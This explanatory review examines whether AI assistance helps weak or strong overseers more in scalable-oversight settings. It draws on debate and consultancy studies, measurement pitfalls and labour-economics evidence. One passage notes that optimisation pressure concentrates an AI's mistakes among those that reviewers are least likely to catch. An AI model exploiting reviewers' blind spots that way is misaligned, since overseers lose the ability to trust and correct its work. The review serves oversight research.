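# Does AI assistance help weaker human overseers more than stronger ones?

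## The question and how to measure who is helped more

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to get reliable judgements, or reliable training signals, on AI work that the overseer could not reliably judge alone, usually with help from other AI systems. The overseer, or judge, decides whether an AI's output is right or acceptable. This may be a person or, in many experiments, a weaker AI model standing in for a person because its verdicts are cheap and quick to collect. Overseers differ widely in skill, and it is unclear whether AI help does more for weak ones or strong ones. The answer would help developers decide whom to hire or train as judges, and whether they can spend money on better assistants instead of better judges.

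### Why overseers need help, and what they decide

AI systems already outperform many of the people who would ordinarily check them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on eight sets of questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while individual participants answered 43.5% correctly. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), people who could use the web checked the facts in AI-written sentences. They were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7%.

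There are still reasons to keep people involved. On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, the human raters' pooled votes scored 71.3%, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Xu and colleagues add that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, and that people need to be involved in judging whether a system's behaviour matches human intentions. The obstacle to human oversight is often time more than ability. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats as central the case where people could understand any single action of the AI if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes too many actions for them to do that. In that case, help is worth having if it leads to better verdicts in the same amount of human time.

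Developers use judges' verdicts to train an AI or to decide whether to accept its work. In training, judges rate a model's outputs, and the training process pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that approving a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward.

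Acceptance is the more familiar use, as when a programmer decides whether to merge an AI's change into a code base, or a laboratory decides whether to rely on an AI's research. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies software that an AI builds from a plain-language request, for a user who lacks the expertise to review the code. Research may be even harder to check. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

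Researchers have proposed several protocols (fixed procedures) for helping the overseer. In an advice protocol, an AI assistant gives the overseer information, such as a suggested answer, a critique or search results, and the overseer considers it before deciding. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines consultancy as a protocol in which one AI argues to the overseer for an answer that the experimenter assigns and that is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for.

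In debate, two AIs argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. Its proponents expect a lie to be easier to refute than to defend. Amplification builds a stronger overseer by letting a person split a question into parts, have AI assistants answer them, and combine the answers. In the fullest version, a new model learns to imitate the person and assistants working together, then becomes the assistant for harder questions.

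### What "helps more" can mean

Most of the evidence on computers at work points to skill-biased technical change, meaning that computers raised the productivity of skilled workers, and the demand for them, relative to unskilled workers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) accordingly describes that period as one in which education protected wages. This history contradicts an analogy often used to predict who benefits from AI assistance, which is that AI should mainly help low-skill overseers because computers mainly helped low-skill workers. The analogy also combines three questions that can have different answers.

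An experimenter can find out which overseers gain most from AI help on a fixed task by measuring each overseer's accuracy on comparable items with and without help. Accuracy without help is the overseer's unaided skill, and the assistance gain is accuracy with help minus unaided skill. Economists call it levelling when assistance narrows the gap between weak and strong performers.

A gain in accuracy does not determine whose labour becomes more valuable, because that depends on the market. A technology complements workers if it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them if it does the work in their place. Suppose an assistant lifts novice code reviewers almost to the level of experienced ones. The novices improve most, but employers may then pay less for any reviewer because so many people can do the job. Alternatively, the growing volume of AI-written code may raise the value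 of the few people who can settle hard cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) uses this kind of economic reasoning to conclude that cheaper prediction raises the value of human judgement in some tasks and lowers it in others.

Anyone who has to rely on a verdict will care more about which overseer judges best with AI help than about which one improves most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI narrowed the gap between less and more educated participants, but the more educated still did better on average with AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it would be hard to use AI help to turn average crowd workers into successful judges of new research in string theory. Such workers might improve a lot with AI help and still be useless as judges.

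### Three measures of the same gain

Who gains most from assistance depends on how we measure the gain. For example, assistance might raise a weak judge's accuracy from 50% to 70% and a strong judge's from 80% to 90%. We write *p*₀ for accuracy without assistance and *p*₁ for accuracy with it.

| Measure | Weak judge, 50% to 70% | Strong judge, 80% to 90% | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points: *p*₁ − *p*₀ | 20 | 10 | Weak |
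| Share of errors removed: (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) | 40% | 50% | Strong |
| Change in log-odds: ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] | 0.85 | 0.81 | About even |

The odds are the ratio of right verdicts to wrong ones. Assistance raises the weak judge's odds from 1 to about 2.33 and the strong judge's from 4 to 9, multiplying them by about 2.33 and 2.25 respectively, so their log-odds rise by nearly the same amount. Log-odds are a useful measure in theory because, on a single question, evidence of a given strength multiplies anyone's odds by the same factor, wherever they start. Near-equal changes in log-odds are therefore roughly what we would expect if the assistant had given both judges the same amount of new evidence.

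The best measure depends on how the verdicts are used. In a batch of 1,000 training labels, help removes 200 of the weak judge's errors and 100 of the strong judge's, so a developer who cannot change judges gains more from assisting the weak one. An operator who already employs the strong judge to guard against serious failures will care that help halves the failures that remain. Someone free to choose between the two would still take the strong judge, who errs on 10% of items with help, compared with 30% for the weak judge, unless the weak one is much cheaper.

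Using more judges can partly make up for lower individual accuracy. If judges erred independently, a majority vote of nine judges who are each 70% accurate would match one judge who is 90% accurate. In practice, judges make some of the same mistakes, so voting helps less. Jain and colleagues collected five or six ratings per sentence from people who were right 75.1% of the time. With independent errors, the majority vote would have been right nearly 90% of the time, but it was right 80.6% of the time. Judges who all consult the same assistant will probably share more errors.

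Accuracy can also be misleading. If the AI is right on 90% of items, a judge who approves everything is 90% accurate but never catches a mistake. Elasky and colleagues therefore score their judges separately on right and wrong answers and average the two scores (macro-F1), which removes the reward for favouring one verdict. How much of an assisted overseer's accuracy comes from deferring to the AI and how much from checking its answers is a separate question.

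Measuring an assistance gain also requires a baseline in which the same judge works alone. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that judges reached 62.1% accuracy with their protocol and 49.2% with standard debate. This 12.9-point difference is not an assistance gain, because it compares two forms of help. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Kenton and colleagues found that debate was better than consultancy on every task, but that it had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

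### Ceilings and lucky scores

Two statistical effects can make weak overseers appear to gain more than they do. One is a ceiling effect, which occurs when a performer is already so good that the test leaves no room for improvement. *SkillAudit* (2026), which compares AI agents with and without an added "skill", defines this as the case where the agent already passes every check without the skill, so the measured gain can only be zero or negative, however good the skill is. A judge who starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, and fewer if the answer key has mistakes. Xu and colleagues dropped one set of factual questions from part of their study because the AI already answered 98.3% of them correctly, so a human partner could add almost nothing.

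Ceiling effects are hard to confirm. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with AI, while a colleague with 15 years and a higher starting score did not. The researchers suggest a ceiling effect, but they also mention differences in trust and working habits, and a sample of two readers is too small to separate these explanations. The more experienced reader was the weaker one without AI, so years of experience can be a poor measure of unaided skill.

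Regression to the mean is the more misleading of the two. Any short test mixes skill with luck, so the people at the bottom of a ranking include many who were unlucky. If a hundred judges are all exactly 70% accurate and each answers 20 questions, chance alone will spread their scores, and the lower half will average about 62% and the upper half about 78%. If they then answer 20 new questions with an assistant that doesn't change their accuracy, both halves will average about 70%. The "weak" judges will seem to have gained 8 points and the "strong" ones to have lost 8.

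Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, ran this kind of exercise for research on brain stimulation. They drew random before and after scores for 50 imaginary subjects, with no treatment effect and no link between the two scores. The correlation between the starting score and the change was −0.67, close to the theoretical value of −0.71. They also give a formula for milder cases. If *k* is the share of the variation in starting scores that is measurement error, and *r* is the true correlation, the observed correlation is *r*(1 − *k*) − *k*. When *k* is 40% and the true correlation is close to zero, the observed correlation is about −0.39.

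Medical researchers have made the same mistake. In many trials, they reported that blood-pressure drugs worked best in the patients with the highest pressure, but according to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, the pattern disappeared under a proper analysis.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. When they computed unaided error and improvement from the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add about 0.36 points of improvement, and this relation was highly significant. It was no longer statistically significant when they measured unaided error on one set of cases and improvement on another.

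One study that meets this test still found levelling. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. They measured each person's baseline accuracy on photographs judged without AI help, measured the effect of help on other photographs, and kept a control group that never saw the AI. Help raised accuracy by 6.9 points on average, and a participant one standard deviation better at baseline gained about 1.6 points less. This is good evidence that weaker performers gained more at this task. The result may not carry over to radiologists, because the task needs no training and the AI beat about 94% of the unaided participants. The gain also didn't make the participants good overseers, since 68% of those with help would have done better by copying the AI.

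### Ways of being a weak overseer

An overseer can be weak because they lack domain knowledge, like a user who cannot read code. This weakness depends on the question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* stresses that even the best experts know only a narrow area. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out one diagnosis without being able to name the right one. Other overseers know enough but lack time or access to the documents that would settle the question. Others have all the information they need but cannot follow the argument.

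Poor calibration, a mismatch between an overseer's confidence and their accuracy, should be considered separately from low ability because it can reduce the gain from AI assistance. Among Caplin and colleagues' participants, 79.5% were overconfident when working alone. At equal ability, participants who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 1.4 points more from the AI. Low ability was associated with a larger gain, but participants with low ability also tended to be poorly calibrated, which was associated with a smaller gain.

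Experiments rarely vary these weaknesses one at a time. Most early debate studies varied access to evidence. The debaters could read a text, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Kenton and colleagues call this limit artificial, and Jiang and colleagues consider it a poor proxy for a difference in ability. The common alternative is to use a less capable model as the judge. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own and the debater solved 62.5%. A gap like that reflects differences in knowledge and reasoning, and probably in calibration.

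Most studies with people either group them by unaided score, schooling or experience, or recruit non-experts, as in the "sandwiching" design of *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In that design, non-experts use a model to do a task that specialists can do but that neither the non-experts nor the model does well alone. These participants are chosen for their lack of domain knowledge, but they may still have knowledge that the model lacks. A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* (2026) found that such knowledge probably contributed to earlier positive results for simple protocols, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

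## What computers did for workers of different skill

Between 1950 and 1996, the share of hours worked in the United States by college graduates rose from 7.8% to 28.3%. Their hourly pay advantage over high-school graduates also grew, from about 37% to about 75%, even though such a large increase in supply should have reduced it. Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998) assembled these figures from census and survey data in *Computing Inequality* and concluded that demand for graduates must have grown even faster than supply. A popular explanation is skill-biased technical change, in which new technology raises demand for skilled workers relative to others, and computers are the obvious candidate for that technology.

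### A two-skill model of the wage gap

Economists usually analyse the gap with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Output *Q* comes from *H* hours of skilled labour and *L* hours of unskilled labour:

*Q* = [(*A*ₕ*H*)^ρ + (*A*ₗ*L*)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (*s* − 1)/*s*

*A*ₕ and *A*ₗ measure how productive technology makes an hour of each kind of labour. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily employers can swap one kind for the other. If skilled labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to unskilled labour, employers raise the ratio of skilled to unskilled hours by about *s*%. Suppose that employers pay each group what its last hour adds to output. The ratio of the skilled wage *w*ₕ to the unskilled wage *w*ₗ is then:

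ln(*w*ₕ/*w*ₗ) = ((*s* − 1)/*s*) ln(*A*ₕ/*A*ₗ) − (1/*s*) ln(*H*/*L*)

The first term is the effect of technology, and the second is the effect of supply, since having more graduates reduces the premium each one earns. The sign of the technology effect depends on *s*. When *s* is above 1, a technology that makes skilled workers relatively more productive raises their relative pay. When *s* is below 1, the same technology lowers their relative pay, because employers need the two kinds of labour in fairly fixed proportions and now have too much skilled labour. Autor, Katz and Krueger put *s* between 1 and 2 for American graduates and non-graduates, with a best guess of 1.4 to 1.5.

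In their figures for 1980 to 1996, the relative supply of graduates grew by 2.49% a year (counting half of the people with some college as graduates), and the wage premium grew by 1.10% a year. With *s* = 1.4, the growth in supply alone would have lowered the premium by 2.49/1.4, or 1.78% a year. The technology term must therefore have added 1.10 + 1.78 = 2.88% a year. Since (*s* − 1)/*s* is 0.286, the ratio *A*ₕ/*A*ₗ must have grown by about 10% a year.

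The same calculation for 1960 to 1980, when supply grew by 3.77% a year and the premium hardly moved, gives about 9% a year. By this estimate, demand shifted towards graduates at nearly the same pace in both periods, and the premium rose after 1980 mostly because the supply of graduates grew more slowly. Autor, Katz and Krueger also cite research by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz on American factories between 1909 and 1929, where electricity and new production methods favoured skilled workers. High schools were turning out so many more of these workers that wage gaps did not widen.

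Nobody measures *A*ₕ/*A*ₗ directly, which weakens the exercise. The ratio is whatever remains after accounting for supply, so it also includes the effects of foreign trade, outsourcing and changes in what consumers buy. Growth of 10% a year for 16 years would multiply it almost fivefold, which is hard to believe as a literal change in productivity. The model can show that demand shifted towards skilled workers, but other evidence is needed to show that computers caused the shift.

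### Computer users, pencil users and industries

*How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991) found that Americans who used computers at work earned 38.4% more per hour than other workers in 1989. The gap fell to 20.6% between workers with similar education, experience and other characteristics, and to 17.6% when they also had the same broad occupation. Krueger's overall estimate of the premium for using a computer was 10 to 15%. College graduates were twice as likely as high-school graduates to use a computer at work (58.2% against 29.3%), so a premium of this size would widen the pay gap between them. Krueger calculated that the spread of computers could account for a third to a half of the rise in the return to education during the 1980s.

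Employers may have given computers to people who would have earned more anyway. Krueger argued against this from the spread of computer use, which rose from 24.6% of workers in 1984 to 37.4% in 1989. If employers had equipped their best workers first, the later users should have lowered the average wage premium for computer use, but it rose slightly.

DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, doubted that using computers explained the higher pay of workers who used them. They found a similar computer premium in German surveys, then ran the same analysis on other tools. Workers who used a pen or pencil earned 11 to 13% more, those who used a telephone earned 12 to 14% more, and those who sat down at work earned about 10% more. Workers who used hammers, screwdrivers and other simple hand tools earned about 10% less. Because pencils did not transform productivity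 in the 1980s, these premiums must mostly reflect the kind of person who holds an office job. In the 1979 survey, about two-thirds of the people who knew how to use a computer did not use one at work, yet they still earned about 14% more.

*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener 2007) analysed the 1998–99 wave of the same German survey, twenty years later, and found that the pencil premium had vanished while a computer premium of around 15% remained. Computer users had also moved much further into analytical and interactive work than pencil users. This weakens the pencil comparison but doesn't prove that computers cause higher pay, since the kind of people who get computers may also have changed. An individual premium is also an imperfect guide to the wider effect, because computers could raise the demand for graduates throughout a firm even if the firm paid nobody extra for using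 a computer.

Autor, Katz and Krueger divided the American economy into 191 industries and found that the shift towards graduates was fastest where computer use grew most. Graduates' share of employment rose by 0.36 percentage points a year between 1979 and 1993, but the fitted relationship predicts a rise of only 0.03 points a year in an industry with no growth in computer use. According to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, computers account for 30 to 50% of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970.

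It is still hard to tell whether computers caused the shift towards graduates, because an industry might hire more graduates for other reasons and then buy them computers. The industries that took up computers fastest after 1984 were already shifting towards graduates in the 1960s, before personal computers existed. However, the relationship between computer uptake and the shift towards graduates was two to four times as strong in later decades. Autor, Katz and Krueger doubted whether it should be read as causal.

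### The task model

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, looked at tasks instead of people to explain why computers favour educated workers. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules written in advance. Bookkeeping is routine, and so is monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. A task is non-routine if nobody can state the rules fully. Non-routine tasks can be analytic or interactive, such as solving a new problem or persuading a client, or manual, such as driving through city traffic.

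The argument starts from the falling price of computing. Computers can replace people at routine tasks, so an employer will pay no more for routine labour than for the computing power that does the same work. Pay for routine work therefore falls with the price of computers. At the lower price, firms buy far more routine processing. It cannot replace non-routine work but makes that work more productive, as when a full search of the literature improves a lawyer's research. Workers then leave routine tasks for other tasks they do well. Educated workers gain most because their advantage lies in analytic and interactive tasks.

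In the formal version, output equals (*routine labour* + *computer capital*)^(1 − β) × (*non-routine labour*)^β, where β lies between 0 and 1. Computers and routine labour are perfect substitutes because they are added together. Each kind of task becomes more valuable when there is more of the other, because the two are multiplied. If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves the wage for a unit of routine work and doubles the wage for a unit of non-routine work.

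Autor, Levy and Murnane tested the model by combining census and survey data for 1960 to 1998 with job descriptions from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, an American catalogue of what each occupation involves. From the 1970s, workers spent less effort on routine tasks and more on non-routine analytic and interactive ones. The change was small in the 1960s and was concentrated in industries that were computerising quickly. It also occurred among workers at every level of education, so a better-schooled workforce cannot be the main reason for it. They estimated that the model can explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that 60% came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

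### The middle of the wage distribution and the problem of timing

The model implies that workers in the middle of the pay scale, rather than the lowest paid, should lose the most ground, a pattern economists call polarisation. Many routine jobs, such as clerical work, bookkeeping and factory production, were in the middle of the scale. Non-routine manual jobs, such as driving or cleaning, paid less, but computers could not do them.

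Autor, Katz and Krueger had already found a hint of this. The share of workers with only a high-school diploma fell sharply in the industries where computer use grew fastest. The share who had not finished high school showed no clear relation to computer use, after adjusting for how educated each industry's workforce was at the start.

Polarisation also partly answers an objection about timing that David Card and John DiNardo raised in 2002. American wage inequality rose rapidly in the early 1980s and then stabilised in the 1990s, even though computers kept getting cheaper and more common. *Computers and the Wage Structure* likewise reports that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s, too early for computers to be the main cause. Autor, Katz and Krueger's own estimates have the same problem, a slowdown in the 1990s that they called surprising. With *s* at 1.4,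 relative demand for graduates grew by 4.65% a year in the 1980s but by only 2 to 3% a year between 1990 and 1996, while the share of workers using a computer kept climbing towards one half.

*The Polarization of the US Labor Market* found that the wage gap between high earners (the 90th percentile) and the median grew steadily from 1980 onwards, while the gap between the median and low earners (the 10th percentile) grew only until about 1987. Both the steady gains at the top and the end of growth in the lower gap fit the task model's predictions. The model explains much less of why low earners fell behind so quickly in the early 1980s. Weaker unions and a minimum wage that lost value to inflation are likely causes.

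Researchers also disagree about whether computers reduced the share of mid-wage jobs. *How computer automation affects occupations* followed narrowly defined American occupations from 1980 and found that those using computers grew faster than others, even when the work was highly routine or paid mid-range wages. Its estimates reject computers as a significant source of job polarisation. This finding about jobs need not conflict with the one about tasks, because when computers take over part of an occupation's work, the service can become cheaper and customers can want enough more of it for the occupation to grow.

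### The Norwegian broadband roll-out

The best causal evidence comes from *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015), a study of the spread of broadband in Norway from 2001 to 2007. The government wanted nationwide coverage but had limited money, so the 428 municipalities received their access points at different times. Terrain and existing roads, tunnels and railways strongly influenced the order. The economists could therefore compare changes in municipalities where coverage was growing with changes over the same years in those still waiting.

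The comparison is fair only if places that got broadband early were not already developing differently from places that got it later. Akerman and colleagues found that when a place got broadband was unrelated to its earlier growth in wages and employment, its mix of industries or the skills of its workforce. Until 2002, broadband tended to reach urban areas sooner, but the results hardly changed when the researchers left out Oslo and the other large cities.

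They linked records of the working-age population to private firms' accounts, so they could measure productivity as well as pay. They measured productivity by output elasticity, the percentage by which a firm's output rises when it spends 1% more on one type of labour. The table shows the estimated effect of going from no broadband coverage to full coverage.

| Education | Hourly wage | Employment rate | Output elasticity |
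|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | +2.0% | +2.3 points | +0.065, from 0.134 |
| High-school diploma | −0.8% (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) | +0.018, from 0.265 (weakly significant) |
| No diploma | −1.1% | −0.4 points (not significant) | −0.027, from 0.298 |

Akerman and colleagues also estimated how the roll-out had changed wages by 2007, this time grouping everyone without a degree together as unskilled. They estimated that skilled workers earned 1.8% more than they would have without it, and unskilled workers 0.6% less. The unskilled loss is not statistically significant because the group combines people without a diploma, whose loss is clear in the table, with high-school graduates, whose loss is uncertain.

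The wage effects look small partly because firms kept most of the benefit. In the short run, only about a fifth of the rise in skilled workers' marginal productivity reached their pay. The effect on firms that adopted broadband because it had become available was much larger, with the output elasticity of skilled labour rising by 0.195 and that of unskilled labour falling by 0.133. These firms already employed more graduates and used more computers than the rest, so broadband might have done less for firms that adopted it later.

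The evidence is against other explanations. The pattern also held in industries that sell on world markets, where local customers with new internet connections could not have changed demand. It remained when telecom and IT consultancy firms were excluded, and the share of firms' staff using PCs did not rise as broadband arrived. Unrecorded extra hours that skilled people might have worked from home would not explain why the least educated workers became less productive.

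Akerman and colleagues then added the content of each job to the analysis. A rise of 10 percentage points in broadband coverage raised wages in jobs at the 75th percentile of abstract work by 0.9% relative to jobs at the 25th. The same comparison for routine work showed a relative fall of 0.2%, and manual work made no difference. These estimates barely changed when the analysis also allowed for education and its interaction with broadband. The results therefore support the task model in a setting where the technology arrived for reasons largely unrelated to the workers. The support is incomplete because the wage data had occupation codes for only about half of the workers.

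### Where digital tools narrowed gaps

*Computers and the Wage Structure* concludes that computers narrowed the pay gap between men and women but widened gaps between education groups, and that their net effect on wage inequality in the years Krueger studied was probably equalising. In Krueger's figures for 1989, 43.4% of women and 32.3% of men used a computer at work. If we take his premium of about 20% at face value, this difference would have raised women's average pay relative to men's by about 2%, while the larger difference in use between college and high-school graduates would have widened their pay gap by about 5%.

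This equalising effect on pay is real, but it is weak evidence about skill. Women used computers more partly because so many held office jobs. A lower-paid group can gain from a tool just by working in the occupations where employers install it, whether or not the tool helps the weaker performers in those occupations. The computer premium also varied with union membership. It was 20.4% for workers outside unions and 7.8% for union members, probably because unions compress pay differences in general.

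Navigation aids for taxi drivers are a better example of a tool that might narrow skill gaps. Autor, Levy and Murnane mention on-board computers that direct cabs as a case where a machine takes over the routine part of a mostly non-routine job. Finding the way used to separate experienced drivers from newcomers. A device that supplies the route removes much of the difference between them, because many people can already do the remaining work of driving through traffic.

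Earlier office technology shows that a machine's effect on workers depends heavily on which part of the work it does. In the nineteenth century, new machines greatly increased the need for clerks because they created routine information work that only people could do. Computers also increased the amount of information work, but they could do the routine part themselves.

### Is judging a task of this kind?

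Most of this evidence compares people in different jobs. In the Norwegian data, 66% of workers with a degree held professional or managerial posts, compared with 14% of those without. Broadband favoured graduates largely because of the work they did. Strong and weak judges do the same work, so we can't infer directly from this evidence which of them gains more from an AI assistant. The taxi example is closer, and it suggests asking which part of judging the assistant takes over and whether judges differ in that part.

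Suppose a reviewer can catch a false claim only by finding the right document and then reading it correctly. A novice finds the document 50% of the time and an expert 90%, but both read it correctly 90% of the time once they have it. The novice therefore catches 45% of false claims and the expert 81%. An assistant that always finds the document raises both to 90%, eliminating the gap between them.

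Now suppose that both find the document 60% of the time, but the novice reads it correctly 50% of the time and the expert 90%. The novice then catches 30% of false claims and the expert 54%. With the same assistant, the novice catches 50% and the expert 90%, so the gap grows from 24 points to 40. The assistant does the same thing equally well in both cases, and only the source of the novice's weakness differs.

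Some of the work of judging AI output is routine in Autor, Levy and Murnane's sense, such as running a test suite or checking a sum. Other parts are non-routine, such as deciding whether a test suite covers what matters or whether an argument supports its conclusion. If AI assistants could do only the routine parts, the older evidence would give some reason to expect strong judges to benefit most. But the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks rested on computers needing explicit rules. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane listed driving in traffic and reading handwriting as work that computers could not do, and they noted that neural networks had so far played little part in the computer revolution. A system that learns from examples does not need written rules, so it can also take over some of the judgement that used to set skilled workers apart.

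## What generative AI does for workers of different skill

Generative AI systems, which produce text, code and other content, learn from examples in this way. In many early experiments, they helped the weakest workers most, whereas computers had previously mostly favored more skilled workers.

### Trials in which weaker workers gained most

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. According to the literature review in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and lower-skilled agents improved by roughly 30 to 34%, while the most experienced agents improved little. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) adds that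 work quality fell slightly among the top fifth of agents.

The usual explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of strong agents. Dang and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Verified, not generated* that it had learned from successful agents' conversations. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) summarises an analysis of the chats, which suggested that the assistant led less-skilled agents to write more like highly skilled ones. The best agents presumably had little to learn from a tool that reproduced what they already did. Eastwood reports in *Workers with less experience gain the most from generative AI* that agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour within two months, while colleagues without it took eight months to reach that rate.

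Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they did before they had it.

The company could pass on good practice this way because it recorded its chats and knew which agents solved customers' problems. Scalable oversight often lacks equivalent data, because if nobody can reliably judge a piece of AI work, there may be no correct verdicts for an assistant to learn from.

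The same literature review covers two other early experiments on written work. Noy and Zhang (2023) studied 444 college-educated professionals and found that access to ChatGPT raised the quality of their writing by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations. Those who wrote worse without it gained more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group on tasks that GPT-4 handled well. Using it improved quality by about 43% for the initially weaker half and 17% for the stronger half.

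The consultants' percentage gains probably overstate how much AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers, because the same number of extra points is a larger percentage of a low score than of a high one. If the percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, regression to the mean would further widen the difference between the two groups' gains.

A newer trial by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues, who wrote the review, avoids both problems. In late 2025, 1,174 Argentine adults each received an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The less educated participants had finished high school but completed less than half of a further qualification.

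Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated. AI raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and those of the more educated by 0.834, so the gap fell by about three quarters, to 0.139. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because the researchers grouped people by schooling rather than by an earlier test score. A ceiling effect is also unlikely to explain it, since scores with AI were still well spread out.

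Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI, including one about its root cause. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had retained something from using it. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations below more educated participants who had also used it. Participants who used the assistant heavily tended to produce a good reply even when they put in little effort, but only those who combined heavy use with sustained work of their own scored much higher on the later questions.

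This matters for overseers because a person can submit a good AI-assisted answer without understanding the problem well enough to judge someone else's answer. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a similar limit in a study of 78 workers at the trading company IG Group. AI made it easier for them to attempt tasks outside their usual roles but did not turn them into experts.

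### Trials in which stronger workers gained most

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a five-month field experiment by Otis, Clarke and colleagues with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp. The assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were doing well at the start gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8%. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and describes the gain more cautiously.

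Imas attributes the difference to weaker owners asking about harder and more open-ended problems. The journal version instead points to differences in which advice owners chose to act on, since strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice.

This could produce a zero average. Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions would raise profits by 10% and half would lower them by 10%. Owners who picked suggestions at random would gain nothing on average. Those who could recognise the good ones would gain, and those who found the bad ones more appealing would lose.

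*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) found a similar pattern among 142 students in a debating competition in Spain. Everyone debated once without AI. Half of the students then received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the remaining debates, while the others could use only ordinary internet resources. Three experienced judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored a recording of each debate.

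ChatGPT raised students' debate scores by 2.2% on average, which was not statistically significant. Among students in the top half after the first debate, those with ChatGPT scored 5.2% higher than those without it (0.47 standard deviations). In the bottom half, ChatGPT made no difference to scores. Stronger students improved on four of the five judging criteria, including refutation and the credibility of their evidence. ChatGPT mainly helped weaker students with clarity.

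Roldán-Monés suggests that stronger performers benefit more when they cannot just copy the AI's answer. A debater has to choose among the arguments ChatGPT offers, remember them, and adapt them to an unpredictable opponent. This is plausible, but the trial was small and used the spring 2023 version of ChatGPT. Fewer than half of the students had used ChatGPT before, so some of the difference might reflect how quickly they learned to use it.

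### Getting and checking good answers as a skill of its own

The people who are best at a task without AI do not always get the most from using it. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to teach themselves how large language models work by studying at least three hours a day for three days. One randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models.

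Students with ChatGPT did better on the final exam on average, but the gains were very uneven. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. The best predictor was what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the ability to write precise prompts, filter and verify the output, and refine it through further questions. Students who scored high on it gained a lot, while low scorers gained little or did worse. Giving novices a map of the topics to study, with a suggested order, made results more even.

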